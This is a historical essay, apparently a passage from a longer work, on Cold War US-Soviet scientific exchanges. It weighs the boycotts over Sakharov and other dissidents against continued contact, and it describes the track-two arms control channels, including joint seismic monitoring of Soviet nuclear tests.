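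After Sakharov's exile, Turchin sent Congress a broader argument that Western concessions weakened the moderates in Moscow. He thought the moderates were the people who believed the West would hit back, so concessions helped their rivals. Supporters of détente believed instead that the moderates needed signs of Western goodwill to win over the hardliners. Turchin suggested suspending all contact with the Soviet Union for perhaps a year and then deciding, based on Soviet behaviour, whether to continue. He would have exempted Eastern Europe, whose governments could not choose their own course. He also thought a boycott would work only if the public supported the idea and Congress did not simply impose it.

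The best evidence that Soviet officials cared about boycotts came from Paul Flory, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He told a U.S. congressional hearing that he had written repeatedly to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet academy, about arrested scientists and had received no answer. In July 1978 he wrote again, warning that he might withdraw from a large meeting in Tashkent where he was due to give the opening lecture. Soviet officials telephoned from Moscow to plead with him, and the academy's first vice-president visited him at Stanford and offered every inducement he could think of. But the vice-president refused to help the arrested scientists, so Flory stayed away, as did seven other Americans who were due to give main lectures.

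Flory also worked with a group called Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky. About 2,400 American scientists signed its pledges to refuse or drastically limit cooperation with the Soviet Union, and 400 French and 100 Australian scientists took similar positions. In April 1979 Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long article in which five members of the Soviet academy, including two of its vice-presidents, accused Americans of obstructing cooperation. The article is the clearest Soviet evidence that the pledges hurt, or at least that someone senior thought they needed an answer.

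The pledges don't seem to have helped the two men they named. By January 1980, according to a letter from members of Congress, prison officials had reportedly put Orlov in a punishment block and greatly reduced his food. Turchin listed 22 well-known activists arrested in the previous three months, but he was still sure that the pledges had saved an unknown number of people from arrest. Flory, too, thought that even ordinary protests might have slowed the arrests. They may both have been right, but nobody can count arrests that did not happen, and by Turchin's account repression had increased sharply in 1979.

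In response to Sakharov's exile, the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded in 1945, introduced a new pledge. Signers would take no part in official exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union until Moscow released him. The federation's members were already taking a harder line than usual. In a poll of 100 of its officials after the invasion of Afghanistan but before the exile, 27 per cent wanted to cancel all government-funded exchange for a significant period, and only 17 per cent wanted to keep science out of the dispute entirely.

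The federation still allowed personal contacts, the mailing of research papers and unofficial meetings on war and peace. It also saw value in having some scientists go and complain while others refused to go. Flory and another Nobel laureate, Christian Anfinsen, signed the pledge and then went to Hamburg as American delegates. They could do both because the pledge covered only exchanges between two countries, and the Forum was a meeting of many countries. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist who also signed, told Congress he hoped exchanges in basic science would continue on a smaller scale.

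### The case for keeping contact

Handler sympathised with Turchin's motives. He even welcomed some Americans' refusal to take part, because it strengthened the position of those who met Soviet scientists face to face. But he thought somebody had to be there to deliver the message. "If we stop talking, we will have given up," he wrote. He told the U.S. Congress hearing that staying away from Hamburg would mean losing a rare chance for other countries to question Soviet delegates about their government's conduct.

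Handler's main precedent dated from September 1973, when the Soviet authorities were campaigning against Sakharov. Forty members of the Soviet academy had signed a statement condemning him. Handler cabled the academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, that harassing or detaining Sakharov would severely affect relations between the two countries' scientists. Sakharov stayed in Moscow for more than six years afterward. Handler believed the cable had given him "some small measure of protection", though he did not tell Congress why he thought so.

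If the cable did work, it worked by threatening to end contact, and that threat loses much of its force once it is carried out. This is a good reason to keep exchanges going, but the threat also requires a willingness to stop them, so Handler's and Turchin's positions were closer than they appear in their letters.

Other witnesses defended contact because it helped scientists who had lost their jobs. Max Gottesman, co-chairman of the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group with 4,000 members, said that Americans on official visits often attended seminars that dissidents and refuseniks held in their homes. The hosts relied on these visits to keep working as scientists and sometimes to stay out of prison. Moscow had three such seminars for refuseniks, and Leningrad had one.

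Mail was a poor substitute for visitors. In 1979 the American Physical Society sent all 50 issues of its journal Physical Review Letters to Yuri Golfand, a prominent refusenik physicist in Moscow, but only seven arrived.

Gottesman wanted a specific penalty for each Soviet violation. If Moscow refused visas to some members of an American delegation, for example, the rest should withdraw. If it replaced well-qualified Soviet scientists with politically reliable ones, the Americans should reject the replacements, even if that meant cancelling the exchange. He said such responses had got some Soviet scientists to conferences and even out of the country, but he named none of them. Anthony Ralston, a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, testified that he had never seen even anecdotal evidence that quiet diplomacy helped persecuted colleagues. These views do not really conflict,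 because Ralston was criticising exchanges that carried on as normal, while Gottesman wanted to attach penalties to them.

Herman Feshbach, the president of the American Physical Society, argued that scientists had less leverage than before, that hardliners were gaining power in Moscow, and that a scientific boycott would be minor beside the grain embargo or an Olympic boycott. He preferred to keep channels open to the more liberal members of Soviet society. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a similar long-term hope. He wrote that many Soviet scientists shared Western values without openly dissenting, and that they might have real influence if the regime changed.

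The Soviet academy had not expelled Sakharov, and Gottesman took this as evidence that academicians were resisting their government, since expulsion would have needed a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot. His interpretation is plausible, but he did not say whether the leadership had tried to hold a vote.

### What the persecuted scientists wanted

Sakharov supported Western pressure on the Soviet Union. In October 1977 the Association for Computing Machinery, which had more than 40,000 members, resolved not to cooperate with any meetings there. Ralston told a U.S. congressional hearing that Sakharov said it had "hit exactly the right nail". In a statement for the same hearing, Senator Robert Dole said that Sakharov, in his essay collection *Alarm and Hope*, urged Western leaders, including scientists, to use all possible leverage, both quiet and public.

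Neither remark is a call to end all contact. On 28 January 1980, soon after his exile, Sakharov warned that the measures against him would allow more repression of dissidents with less chance of the world finding out. Foreign visitors were one way news of such repression reached other countries.

Two American physicists, Bernard Cooper and John Parmentola, asked refuseniks about contact with American scientists. They hoped to attend an international conference that refusenik scientists held in Moscow in December 1978, but Soviet officials denied visas to them and three other Americans. They applied again and spent a week in Moscow and Leningrad early in 1979. Their trip report, which the U.S. Congress reprinted, describes the refuseniks as bitter about some American exchanges but eager for American visitors.

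The refuseniks were distressed that the US government and the academy had signed new exchange agreements that February, a few days after the Soviet authorities cancelled Shcharansky's right to a visit from his mother. They saw the signing as weakness, and those in Moscow said the Soviet government had exploited it in the Soviet media.

They wanted Americans to visit. The trip report advises talking to both official scientists and refuseniks, and pressing particular Soviet officials about particular cases. Everyone Cooper and Parmentola met thought this was a very effective way to help refuseniks leave, and the report lists which directors and administrators to approach about whom. One was Anatoly Logunov, the rector of Moscow State University. The authorities were refusing to let the computer scientist Irina Brailovsky emigrate because of secrets she had supposedly learned at work. Logunov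 had admitted that he had not signed a letter stating that her work at the university involved no secrecy. An American physicist who knew him could ask him to sign it, which was within his power.

However, Soviet officials could also break their promises. In September 1978 a group of American district attorneys raised the case of Peter Balshem, a refusenik physicist, with the chief prosecutor in Tashkent. Soviet officials promised to process his application at once and favourably. Five months later he still had no permission to leave.

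One Soviet witness, the physicist Andrei Tverdokhlebov, would not take sides. He was a close friend of Sakharov and had left the Soviet Union only nine days before the hearing. The chairman asked him whether it would be better to cut off all scientific contact or keep as much as possible. Tverdokhlebov replied that the main thing was for American scientists to go on supporting human rights activists, and that he trusted them to find the best methods. He would not judge Turchin's boycott proposal until he had talked with Turchin.

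These few people can't speak for every dissident, and refuseniks who received American visitors were bound to value visits. But their wishes were fairly consistent. They wanted Americans to press Soviet officials, keep visiting and avoid friendly signing ceremonies. The academy's moratorium came close to this because it spared individual visits. Its main danger for refuseniks was that individuals would stop travelling too, as Handler had said he would in their place.

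### The council's vote and the Hamburg meeting

The academy's council explained its 10 to 3 vote rather reluctantly. According to Nature, it saw no long-term benefit to the country in adjusting scientific exchanges after every political event, but its members had repeatedly asked it to act. Saunders Mac Lane, chairing the council, telegraphed Aleksandrov his "profound hope" that Sakharov's safety and freedom of movement would be protected. He also hoped circumstances would soon change enough for the full programme to resume.

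The telegram, as Nature quoted it, contained no terms. The federation's pledge, by contrast, included a condition that Moscow could meet by releasing Sakharov from exile. The council did not publicly offer such a bargain, at least in its first announcement, and its vote seems more like an expression of members' anger than an attempt to negotiate.

The Hamburg meeting opened on 18 February 1980. Turchin had predicted that outspoken delegates would be a minority and would get a very mild resolution at best. They did somewhat better. Forty-nine Western delegates, ten of them American, signed a cable asking the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to let Sakharov return to Moscow or leave the country. According to a report in Chemical and Engineering News that the U.S. Congress reprinted, Western scientists preferred no final statement to one that omitted human rights. The Soviet delegation had apparently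 been told to bring home an agreement, which gave the Western side some leverage.

The two sides argued until five in the morning before the Soviet delegation accepted a text that called respect for human rights one of the foundations for better scientific cooperation. No earlier agreement had formally linked the two. But the statement did not mention Sakharov, as Nature noted, and it had no means of enforcement. Sakharov remained in Gorky for almost seven more years.

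### Why the academy resumed contact in 1985

The council kept extending its moratorium, and Sakharov remained in exile. According to the National Research Council, the council restored cooperation in 1985 because it realised that its contacts with the Soviet academy had withered and that it no longer had a realistic hope of getting the academy to intervene effectively in human rights cases. The National Research Council's account mentions no Soviet concession in return.

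This looks like an admission that the moratorium had deprived dissidents of a useful channel, but the channel had never been very good. In 1980 Handler told Congress that Aleksandrov answered his letters, though not most other people's. Even when Aleksandrov did answer, his reply could be useless. In March 1977, when exchanges were running normally, he replied by cable to the American Physical Society about Mark Azbel, a well-known physicist who had been waiting more than four years to emigrate. Aleksandrov said that Azbel did not work in the academy and that he had no information about Azbel's seminar. Azbel had been a professor at the Landau Institute for Theoretical Physics until its director and two colleagues forced him out because he wanted to emigrate.

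Soviet officials gave much the same answer after contact resumed. The National Research Council reports that the Soviet academy would intervene only for scientists who had been its employees, and that these made up less than 10 per cent of the names on American lists. The academy often said that other applicants had once known state secrets, but there was no rule about how long they had to wait before they could travel. Aleksandrov was already disclaiming responsibility in 1977, so the moratorium can't have caused this attitude. At most, it lost the Americans some goodwill and a correspondent who occasionally replied.

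In private, Soviet academy officials told American visitors that they wanted all the refuseniks to leave because they were not contributing to Soviet science. The Americans answered that the refuseniks wanted to leave because nobody let them contribute. If the officials meant what they said, the main obstacle was the security services and the party leadership. Boycotting the Soviet academy and befriending it would then have had the same weakness, because its leaders could not free prisoners or issue exit visas.

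### Did either approach free anyone?

Conditions became worse during the moratorium. In November 1980 the police arrested Irina Brailovsky's husband, Victor, who hosted one of the Moscow seminars, and a court later sent him into internal exile. Jewish emigration, which included many refusenik scientists, fell from about 51,000 in 1979 to fewer than 1,000 in 1984. The collapse of détente is a much more likely cause than the cancellation of workshops. Still, these figures make it harder to believe that the boycott was protecting people.

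The return of contact did not bring quick relief either. Jewish emigration stayed at around 1,000 a year in 1985 and 1986. Shcharansky left in February 1986 in an East-West prisoner exchange. Orlov left that October under a US-Soviet deal that also covered an American journalist whom the KGB had arrested. Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, after Gorbachev telephoned him in Gorky. By 1988, according to the National Research Council, thousands of refuseniks were getting permission to leave each year.

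That year the presidents of the two academies held a press conference in Moscow. Guri Marchuk, who had succeeded Aleksandrov, became the first Soviet official to acknowledge publicly that his country's human rights record was unsatisfactory and that many scientists had suffered. The National Research Council calls this probably the most significant direct effect of the American academy's stand on human rights, which seems a generous verdict on its own organisation's work. The Council also writes that Sakharov returned "at about the same time", but he had been back for more than a year, so Marchuk's admission cannot have helped to free him. By 1988 Soviet officials were also admitting many past wrongs. Still, the press conference shows that contact gave Soviet scientists an occasion to say such things in public.

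The best evidence that the boycott helped would be a Soviet record of officials weighing the loss of exchanges while deciding what to do with a prisoner. The Pravda article shows that the pledges annoyed officials, but not that the pledges changed a decision. It would also be evidence if prisoners whose foreign colleagues were boycotting on their behalf had been treated better than similar prisoners without such support. About 2,400 American pledges supported Orlov and Shcharansky, and each man spent about nine years in prison, camp or exile.

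Sakharov was sent into internal exile, a milder punishment than a labour camp. Handler had credited Sakharov's earlier safety to his standing as a physicist. Weisskopf suspected that the authorities were relatively lenient mainly to placate Sakharov's supporters among Soviet scientists, and less to please his friends abroad.

A concession soon after a specific threat would also count as evidence. Handler's 1973 cable is the most promising case, but the Soviet government may have had its own reasons for leaving Sakharov alone. Flory's threat over Tashkent brought a distinguished visitor but no help for the prisoners. The Association for Computing Machinery began campaigning for Turchin in 1975, and he emigrated in 1977. But the association did not adopt its boycott until late October 1977, so nearly all of that campaign consisted of letters, telegrams and publicity. Ralston admitted that there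 was no way to estimate how much effect it had.

Supporters of contact have the same difficulty proving that it secured releases. They have better evidence that visits brought scientific news and company to people the authorities had cut off.

In 1985 and 1986, Moscow regained the exchanges before it let Sakharov go, which weakens the case that the moratorium worked as leverage. This order of events is also weak evidence for contact, since Gorbachev had begun seeking arms agreements, better relations with the West and reform at home. Western scientists may have influenced him indirectly, by making Sakharov so famous that a Soviet leader who wanted the West's trust could hardly leave him in Gorky. But both the scientists who refused to travel and those who went and complained had helped to make him famous.

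## Contacts on nuclear danger that survived the cuts

The Americans who cut contact over Sakharov still wanted to talk to Soviet scientists about nuclear war. The academy's council exempted arms control talks from its moratorium, and the Federation of American Scientists' pledge allowed unofficial meetings on war and peace. Both groups later built new channels to Moscow while refusing much ordinary cooperation. A few American ideas and one American project reached the Soviet leadership through these channels. There is much less evidence that the contacts steadied the two governments in a crisis.

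### The academies' committees

In May 1980, three months after the vote for the moratorium, the American academy set up a 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control, led by Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. According to the Soviet academy's letter to the Communist Party, reproduced by the Bukovsky Archive, the Americans wanted scientists from both countries to discuss security problems and pass recommendations to their own governments without much publicity. Unofficial dialogue of this kind, in which experts report to their governments but do not represent them, is often called track two.

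The talks took a long time to arrange. The party gave its approval in December 1980, but the Soviet academy also had to clear its delegation with the foreign ministry and the party's science department. According to the National Research Council, the two sides held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular meeting in January 1982, about a year and a half after the Americans proposed the talks. The committees had met 30 times by 2004.

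The American members included Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had long advised the US government on weapons. From 1982 the Soviet chairman was Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet academy. He also advised the Central Committee on high-technology weapons, so the Americans were talking to someone with access to the leadership.

Participants claim that their contacts first affected policy in 1983. Early that year Velikhov discussed a ban on antisatellite weapons with Garwin and others at a meeting of the two committees. In August the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing such weapons, and it submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. In his 1989 article *Arms Control Physics*, Frank von Hippel writes that the discussions helped persuade Moscow to stop testing, and that the draft owed a good deal to a model treaty by Garwin and another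 American physicist. The claim about the draft is stronger, because anyone can compare the two texts. Moscow also had its own reason to stop testing, since President Reagan had announced in March that he wanted to build defences, many of them in space, against nuclear missiles.

### The federation goes to Moscow

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, led to the second channel. A group of Soviet academicians wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. In 1964 American scientists had argued to Soviet colleagues that such systems would not stop a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race. Von Hippel credits two senior Soviet physicists with persuading their government of this, which contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

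Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly. Velikhov, who had just founded a Committee of Soviet Scientists on nuclear issues, then invited its leaders to Moscow. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and then the federation's chairman, writes that they accepted despite the partial boycott they had joined over Sakharov. The federation's pledge included an exception, so this was less of a reversal than it sounds. Still, Velikhov, their host, was a vice-president of the Soviet academy, which made the meeting barely unofficial. Four Americans went in November 1983.

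Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to teach a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, about arms control. He said he also wanted to reverse the roles of the 1960s, with Soviet scientists now trying to talk Washington out of missile defence and American scientists acting as intermediaries.

Von Hippel writes that the Soviet committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate, but he thinks it had more effect in Moscow. Its studies recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead of a Soviet Star Wars, and Gorbachev adopted this policy after he came to power in 1985. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, writes that Moscow phased out most of its comparable programmes over the next two years.

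The Americans' part in this is less clear. Von Hippel gives Garwin a key role in explaining the weaknesses of the American designs to Soviet scientists. But an obituary of Velikhov by four of his colleagues describes an earlier Soviet review of a plan to put missile interceptors in orbit (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*). Velikhov took part in the review, in about 1980, and the plan was dropped because it would have cost too much and been too vulnerable. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, also says that Soviet scientists succeeded in playing down missile defence in the 1970s as well as the 1980s. The Americans probably gave Velikhov better arguments for a conclusion he had already reached.

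These contacts may have contributed more to a later decision. Gorbachev at first refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States stayed within the 1972 treaty. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, told his hosts that they had the order backwards, because Star Wars would lose its political support in the United States if both sides began to disarm. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista quotes his remarks in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023).

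Gorbachev kept his condition for almost two more years. In February 1987 Sakharov, newly back from exile, made an argument similar to Stone's earlier one at a forum Velikhov had organised in Moscow, and Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended dropping the condition in a memo. Gorbachev was now ready to listen and soon dropped it. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles. By then Congress had limited Star Wars to research, so the programme looked less threatening.

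(Velikhov's colleagues also write that planning for the forum put "overwhelming pressure" on the Politburo to let Sakharov return. If so, contact helped to free him where the boycott had failed. They cite no document for this, and they were writing a tribute to a friend.)

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The best-documented result of these contacts concerned nuclear testing. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a halt. American weapons laboratories had long argued that a small underground explosion might be mistaken for an earthquake if it was recorded only by instruments outside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had never accepted the intrusive inspections that the United States wanted.

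That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private foreign group might be able to set up seismometers in the Soviet Union. Von Hippel found three groups with plans. Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey wanted to expand an existing scientific agreement with the Soviet academy. An international association of legislators wanted to monitor a halt that both countries had joined. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, proposed privately run stations in both countries. The first two plans needed Washington's cooperation, so only Cochran's group could go ahead.

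The Soviet foreign ministry found Cochran's plan unacceptable, and he was ready to give up. Stone suggested trying the Soviet academy instead, and took him to a meeting with its representatives in Virginia in March 1986. Roald Sagdeev, the delegation's leader and director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, liked the idea. In May, Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov spent a weekend seeking his government's approval and then signed an agreement with Cochran's organisation. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and were soon taking measurements between 100 and 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

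They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. A 1979 recording from Norway had shown only a distant earthquake at low frequencies, but at slightly higher ones it also showed a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away. In Kazakhstan the team later put permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. American and Soviet seismologists also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

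Some kinds of rock carry seismic waves more efficiently than others, so the same explosion can look larger in one place than in another. In *A Common Language of the Earth* (2021), a dissertation on joint research in the earth sciences, the historian Anna Amramina writes that American officials who ignored this overestimated the size of Soviet tests and then accused Moscow of breaking a treaty limit.

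The Soviet leadership nearly stopped the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that many Politburo members objected to opening a test site when the Americans were not opening theirs, and that Gorbachev asked him whether the work should continue. Velikhov said he replied that the Americans were already there. This is his own account, and it sounds a little polished. If it is true, a quick agreement between scientists committed the Soviet government to a project its leaders might well have refused if asked first.

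Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, helped Representative Edward Markey draft a measure to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. On 8 August 1986 Markey showed the House of Representatives the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, and the House passed the measure that month. The Senate took another six years to agree. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and continued until 1990.

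Some of the best evidence that the project mattered came from an opponent who had no reason to flatter the scientists. Colonel Ed Nawrocki worked for Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who led much of the resistance to a test ban. Nawrocki explained that his office had made verification its main public objection to a ban, and that the project set out to undermine that objection.

### Nuclear winter and the supercomputers

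Soviet and American scientists also cooperated on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the earth. In December 1983 Velikhov and three Soviet colleagues spoke about it at a forum in the US Senate, at the invitation of Senator Edward Kennedy.

One of the Soviet researchers was Vladimir Alexandrov, a climate modeller who often worked in the United States. He used a Cray supercomputer there, which could run a calculation in about six minutes instead of the two days it took in the Soviet Union. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) tells his story, largely through Michael MacCracken, an American climate scientist who hosted him at his home.

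American intelligence officials feared that other Soviet visitors might use such machines to break codes or design weapons, and in 1986 the Reagan administration sought new limits on access to them. The worry was reasonable, whatever Alexandrov himself was doing, because the machine he used was nearly 500 times as fast as the one at home. Soviet officials were suspicious too. After MacCracken held a brunch for Alexandrov and some local clergy, a man MacCracken met on a visit to Moscow, and took to be from the KGB, wanted to hear all about it. Alexandrov disappeared in Spain in March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

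The joint work added little to the science. Von Hippel writes that the Soviet studies did more to spread international concern about nuclear winter than to explain the phenomenon, partly because Soviet computers were limited. None of the participants, in their accounts, connects the work to a particular Soviet decision about weapons. The work did give scientists from both sides a subject on which neither government could claim it would win.

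### Steadying relations in a crisis

Supporters of contact often made the larger claim that scientists who knew each other could help prevent a war. In *Transnational organizations and the Cold War* (2010), Evangelista wrote that much evidence suggests transnational organizations helped keep the Cold War from turning into a hot one. The National Research Council calls the relationship between the academies "an important rudder of stability", but names no crisis in which it changed what either government did.

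The war scare of 1983 is the hardest test for these contacts. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials. The federation's delegation did not reach Moscow until late November, too late to calm them. The academies' committees had been meeting since 1981 and could have carried a message, but von Hippel's account of their work in 1983 is about antisatellite weapons.

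In a crisis, a message has to reach the right people quickly, and the sender has to know that it will. The federation could not be sure of this. In the interview *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel says he and his colleagues hoped their Soviet partners were influential but did not know. They learned only after March 1985 that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev, a man they had never heard of. The academies' channel was more official but slower to set up, and Soviet delegates needed approved instructions before the two sides could start.

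MacCracken was at a nuclear winter conference in the Soviet Union when Reagan joked into a live microphone that he was about to bomb the country. A Soviet scientist rushed into MacCracken's room to tell him that Reagan had announced an attack. The scientist was not a decision-maker, and the alarm would have ended without MacCracken, although having an American there might help at such a moment.

The contacts are better understood as a way to prepare ideas before governments wanted them. Von Hippel compares independent scientists to scouts who map ground that government experts can occupy later. He argues that governments dislike sponsoring research on policies they have not yet chosen, because the results may weaken objections they want to raise. Preparing ideas early could make a future crisis less likely, which is valuable, but it is different from calming one that has already begun.

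### Did Soviet leaders listen, or just use the scientists?

Evangelista has done the most thorough research on whether such contacts changed Soviet policy. *Unarmed Forces* (1999) used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that activists and scientists who worked across borders "at times" played a crucial role by giving a closed society information and ideas. His earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), credited them with considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defence in the 1980s.

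The case for influence in the 1980s rests heavily on what the scientists themselves remembered, with less direct support from the archives than one might expect. The article's notes cite party documents from 1957 to 1960 on how officials handled scientists' meetings about a test ban. But Evangelista relied on a conversation with Sagdeev for procedures in the 1980s, and on an interview with Velikhov for much of Velikhov's part. He also found a 1972 document in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet participant in the Pugwash conferences, an international series of scientists' meetings. It states that several Pugwash proposals later contributed to treaties, but Millionshchikov was reporting on his own movement. In 1994 Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

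Sceptics can point to the party's control over delegations and to how well Velikhov's arguments suited Soviet interests. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the superpowers' arms talks, finds that Moscow framed its idea of strategic stability to hold back Reagan's nuclear build-up. It also finds that Washington used the same language while trying to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour. A Soviet scientist who told Americans that missile defence was futile and dangerous may have been right, but he was also helping his government.

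Others attribute Soviet restraint to larger forces. Herbert Abrams's review of *Unarmed Forces* (Abrams 2001) contrasts Evangelista's argument with the popular view, which Abrams rejects, that Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev into restraint. The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) stress Soviet economic decline. Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race, rough nuclear equality and memories of the Second World War among the reasons for Soviet restraint. These larger forces explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race better than they explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan even though his foreign ministry had turned them down.

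Some Soviet scientists contradicted their government. A paper they brought to a joint workshop in Florida in February 1988 found no technical basis for Gorbachev's claim that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. That May, Sagdeev signed a proposal to ban nuclear reactors in orbit, and the Soviet space-reactor community attacked it through the state news agency. Both episodes date from Gorbachev's period of openness, so they are weak evidence of how freely Soviet delegates could speak in 1982.

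Soviet propaganda could also involve real concessions. In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran arranged for American physicists to measure radiation from a live warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Steve Fetter, who took the measurements, recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that Soviet weapons scientists disapproved and Gorbachev overruled them. Fetter calls the visit part of a "peace offensive" but says it changed American minds about Soviet willingness to accept inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a verified limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. It got a politically binding cap of 880 for each country, outside the main treaty.

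Evangelista's theory partly explains this mixture. Soviet scientists needed the party's permission to talk to foreigners, but the few who had access to the leader could get an idea adopted quickly. American scientists were freer but had to compete with many other groups for attention. Party control therefore limited what Velikhov could say but also gave him the access that made him worth talking to.

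### Did the protected channels need the ordinary ones?

Preserving contacts on nuclear danger did not require keeping every exchange going. The academy set up its arms control committee during its own moratorium, and the federation went to Moscow while boycotting official exchanges. Evangelista warns that linking cooperation to disputes such as Afghanistan or human rights can hinder it, but those applying the penalty here had deliberately exempted security contacts.

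Protecting the security talks did not stop other kinds of communication from declining. The American academy's contacts on human rights had dwindled by 1985, even though the arms control committees had been meeting regularly for three years.

The people in the protected channels had often met through ordinary science. Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion programme, which cooperated with Western laboratories, and he had visited Princeton's plasma laboratory several times before he met von Hippel. He greeted the 1983 delegation at the airport in a Princeton tie. John Holdren, one of the four Americans, had dealt with him on fusion since the 1970s. Sagdeev had opened Soviet space science to foreign partners. These contacts made it easier for the two sides to talk, and by von Hippel's account Velikhov and Sagdeev were comfortable with Americans and fluent in English.

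But security talks had developed separately from ordinary exchanges, and neither Stone nor von Hippel needed such an exchange to meet his Soviet contacts. Pugwash had brought Soviet and American scientists together since 1957, and Stone had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for limits on missile defence. Von Hippel first met Velikhov in the summer of 1983, at a physicians' meeting about nuclear war.

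The seismic project is the clearest evidence that these contacts depended on earlier scientific exchanges. Since 1973 American seismologists had worked at a Soviet field station in Tajikistan under the environmental agreement, one of 11 agreements between the two governments. Their Soviet partner, the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, later supplied the Soviet team for the test monitoring in Kazakhstan. The Kazakhstan network used a design by Evernden, who had started from an existing scientific agreement. Amramina treats the test monitoring as part of this longer collaboration.

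That collaboration survived the cuts partly because it attracted little notice. Shamita Das, a young earthquake researcher in New York, told Amramina that when visits by prominent scientists stopped, the organisers sent the "lowest-level people" instead. Das made 14 trips to the Soviet Union between 1980 and 1990 and became fluent in Russian.

Not all the Americans who went to Kazakhstan had such experience. Amramina reports that Frank Vernon, a seismologist from California, joined so quickly that he had no time for Russian lessons, and his group relied on interpreters. The experienced partners seem to have been mainly on the Soviet side. Cochran's group could hire seismologists at short notice because the Soviet institute already knew how to work with Americans.

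The ordinary programmes probably helped the protected channels without being strictly necessary to them. The benefit lasted for years. Velikhov's visits to Princeton and the first joint seismology dated from the 1970s, so the scientists involved in 1983 and 1986 were still relying on ties formed before the cuts. Five years of reduced contact were too short to end those ties. A break long enough for that generation to retire would have been a harder test of whether the channels could survive without the ordinary programmes.

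## How participants and historians later judged the exchanges

Most organisers and participants who later spoke about the exchanges thought they had been worthwhile. Some said the exchanges had even helped bring down the Soviet Union by showing members of its elite how people in the West lived and worked. If they were right, the United States risked something more valuable than scientific results in 1980. But their evidence is mostly a few striking careers and the opinions of people who had spent much of their working lives on the programmes.

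### Sher's interviews

Gerson Sher started working on the interacademy exchange in 1973 and later spent twenty years at the National Science Foundation, coordinating its exchanges with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. His book *From Pugwash to Putin* (2019) combines a history of sixty years of scientific cooperation with participants' own accounts. According to his conference talk *The Great Experiment*, he interviewed 62 scientists, diplomats, managers and others from both countries.

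Sher asked participants why they had taken part, what they had expected and what they had learned. Some of their stories are about scientific work, such as research on gravitational waves, on which Thorne and Braginsky collaborated. Others are about classified chalkboards, "phantom scientists" and gunfire at weather stations. Paul Josephson, a historian who reviewed Sher's book, lists the problems it covers, including money, logistics, secrecy, corruption and disputes over intellectual property.

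Sher evidently did not hide the difficulties, but he drew on a narrow range of witnesses. In an otherwise admiring review, *Capturing the human side of Cold War science*, Charbonneau (2020) wrote that a sceptic might see an inherent positive bias, because Sher relies mainly on people who had dedicated their lives to collaboration or the foreign service. Sher would have had much more trouble finding a scientist who made one fruitless trip in 1978 and never went back. Josephson adds that Sher did the interviews in three weeks. At about three a day, he can't have had much time for follow-up questions.

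The interviews also cover the 1990s, when the United States and other countries spent hundreds of millions of dollars to keep Russian science going. The historian Loren Graham, who had been an exchange scholar in Moscow in 1961, calls this the largest scientific aid programme in history (Graham, in *Why the Silence?*). A Russian who got an American grant in 1992 had good reason to remember Americans fondly, whatever the exchanges of the 1970s had been like. But Graham expects most Russians would now play the aid down or deny that there was much of it.

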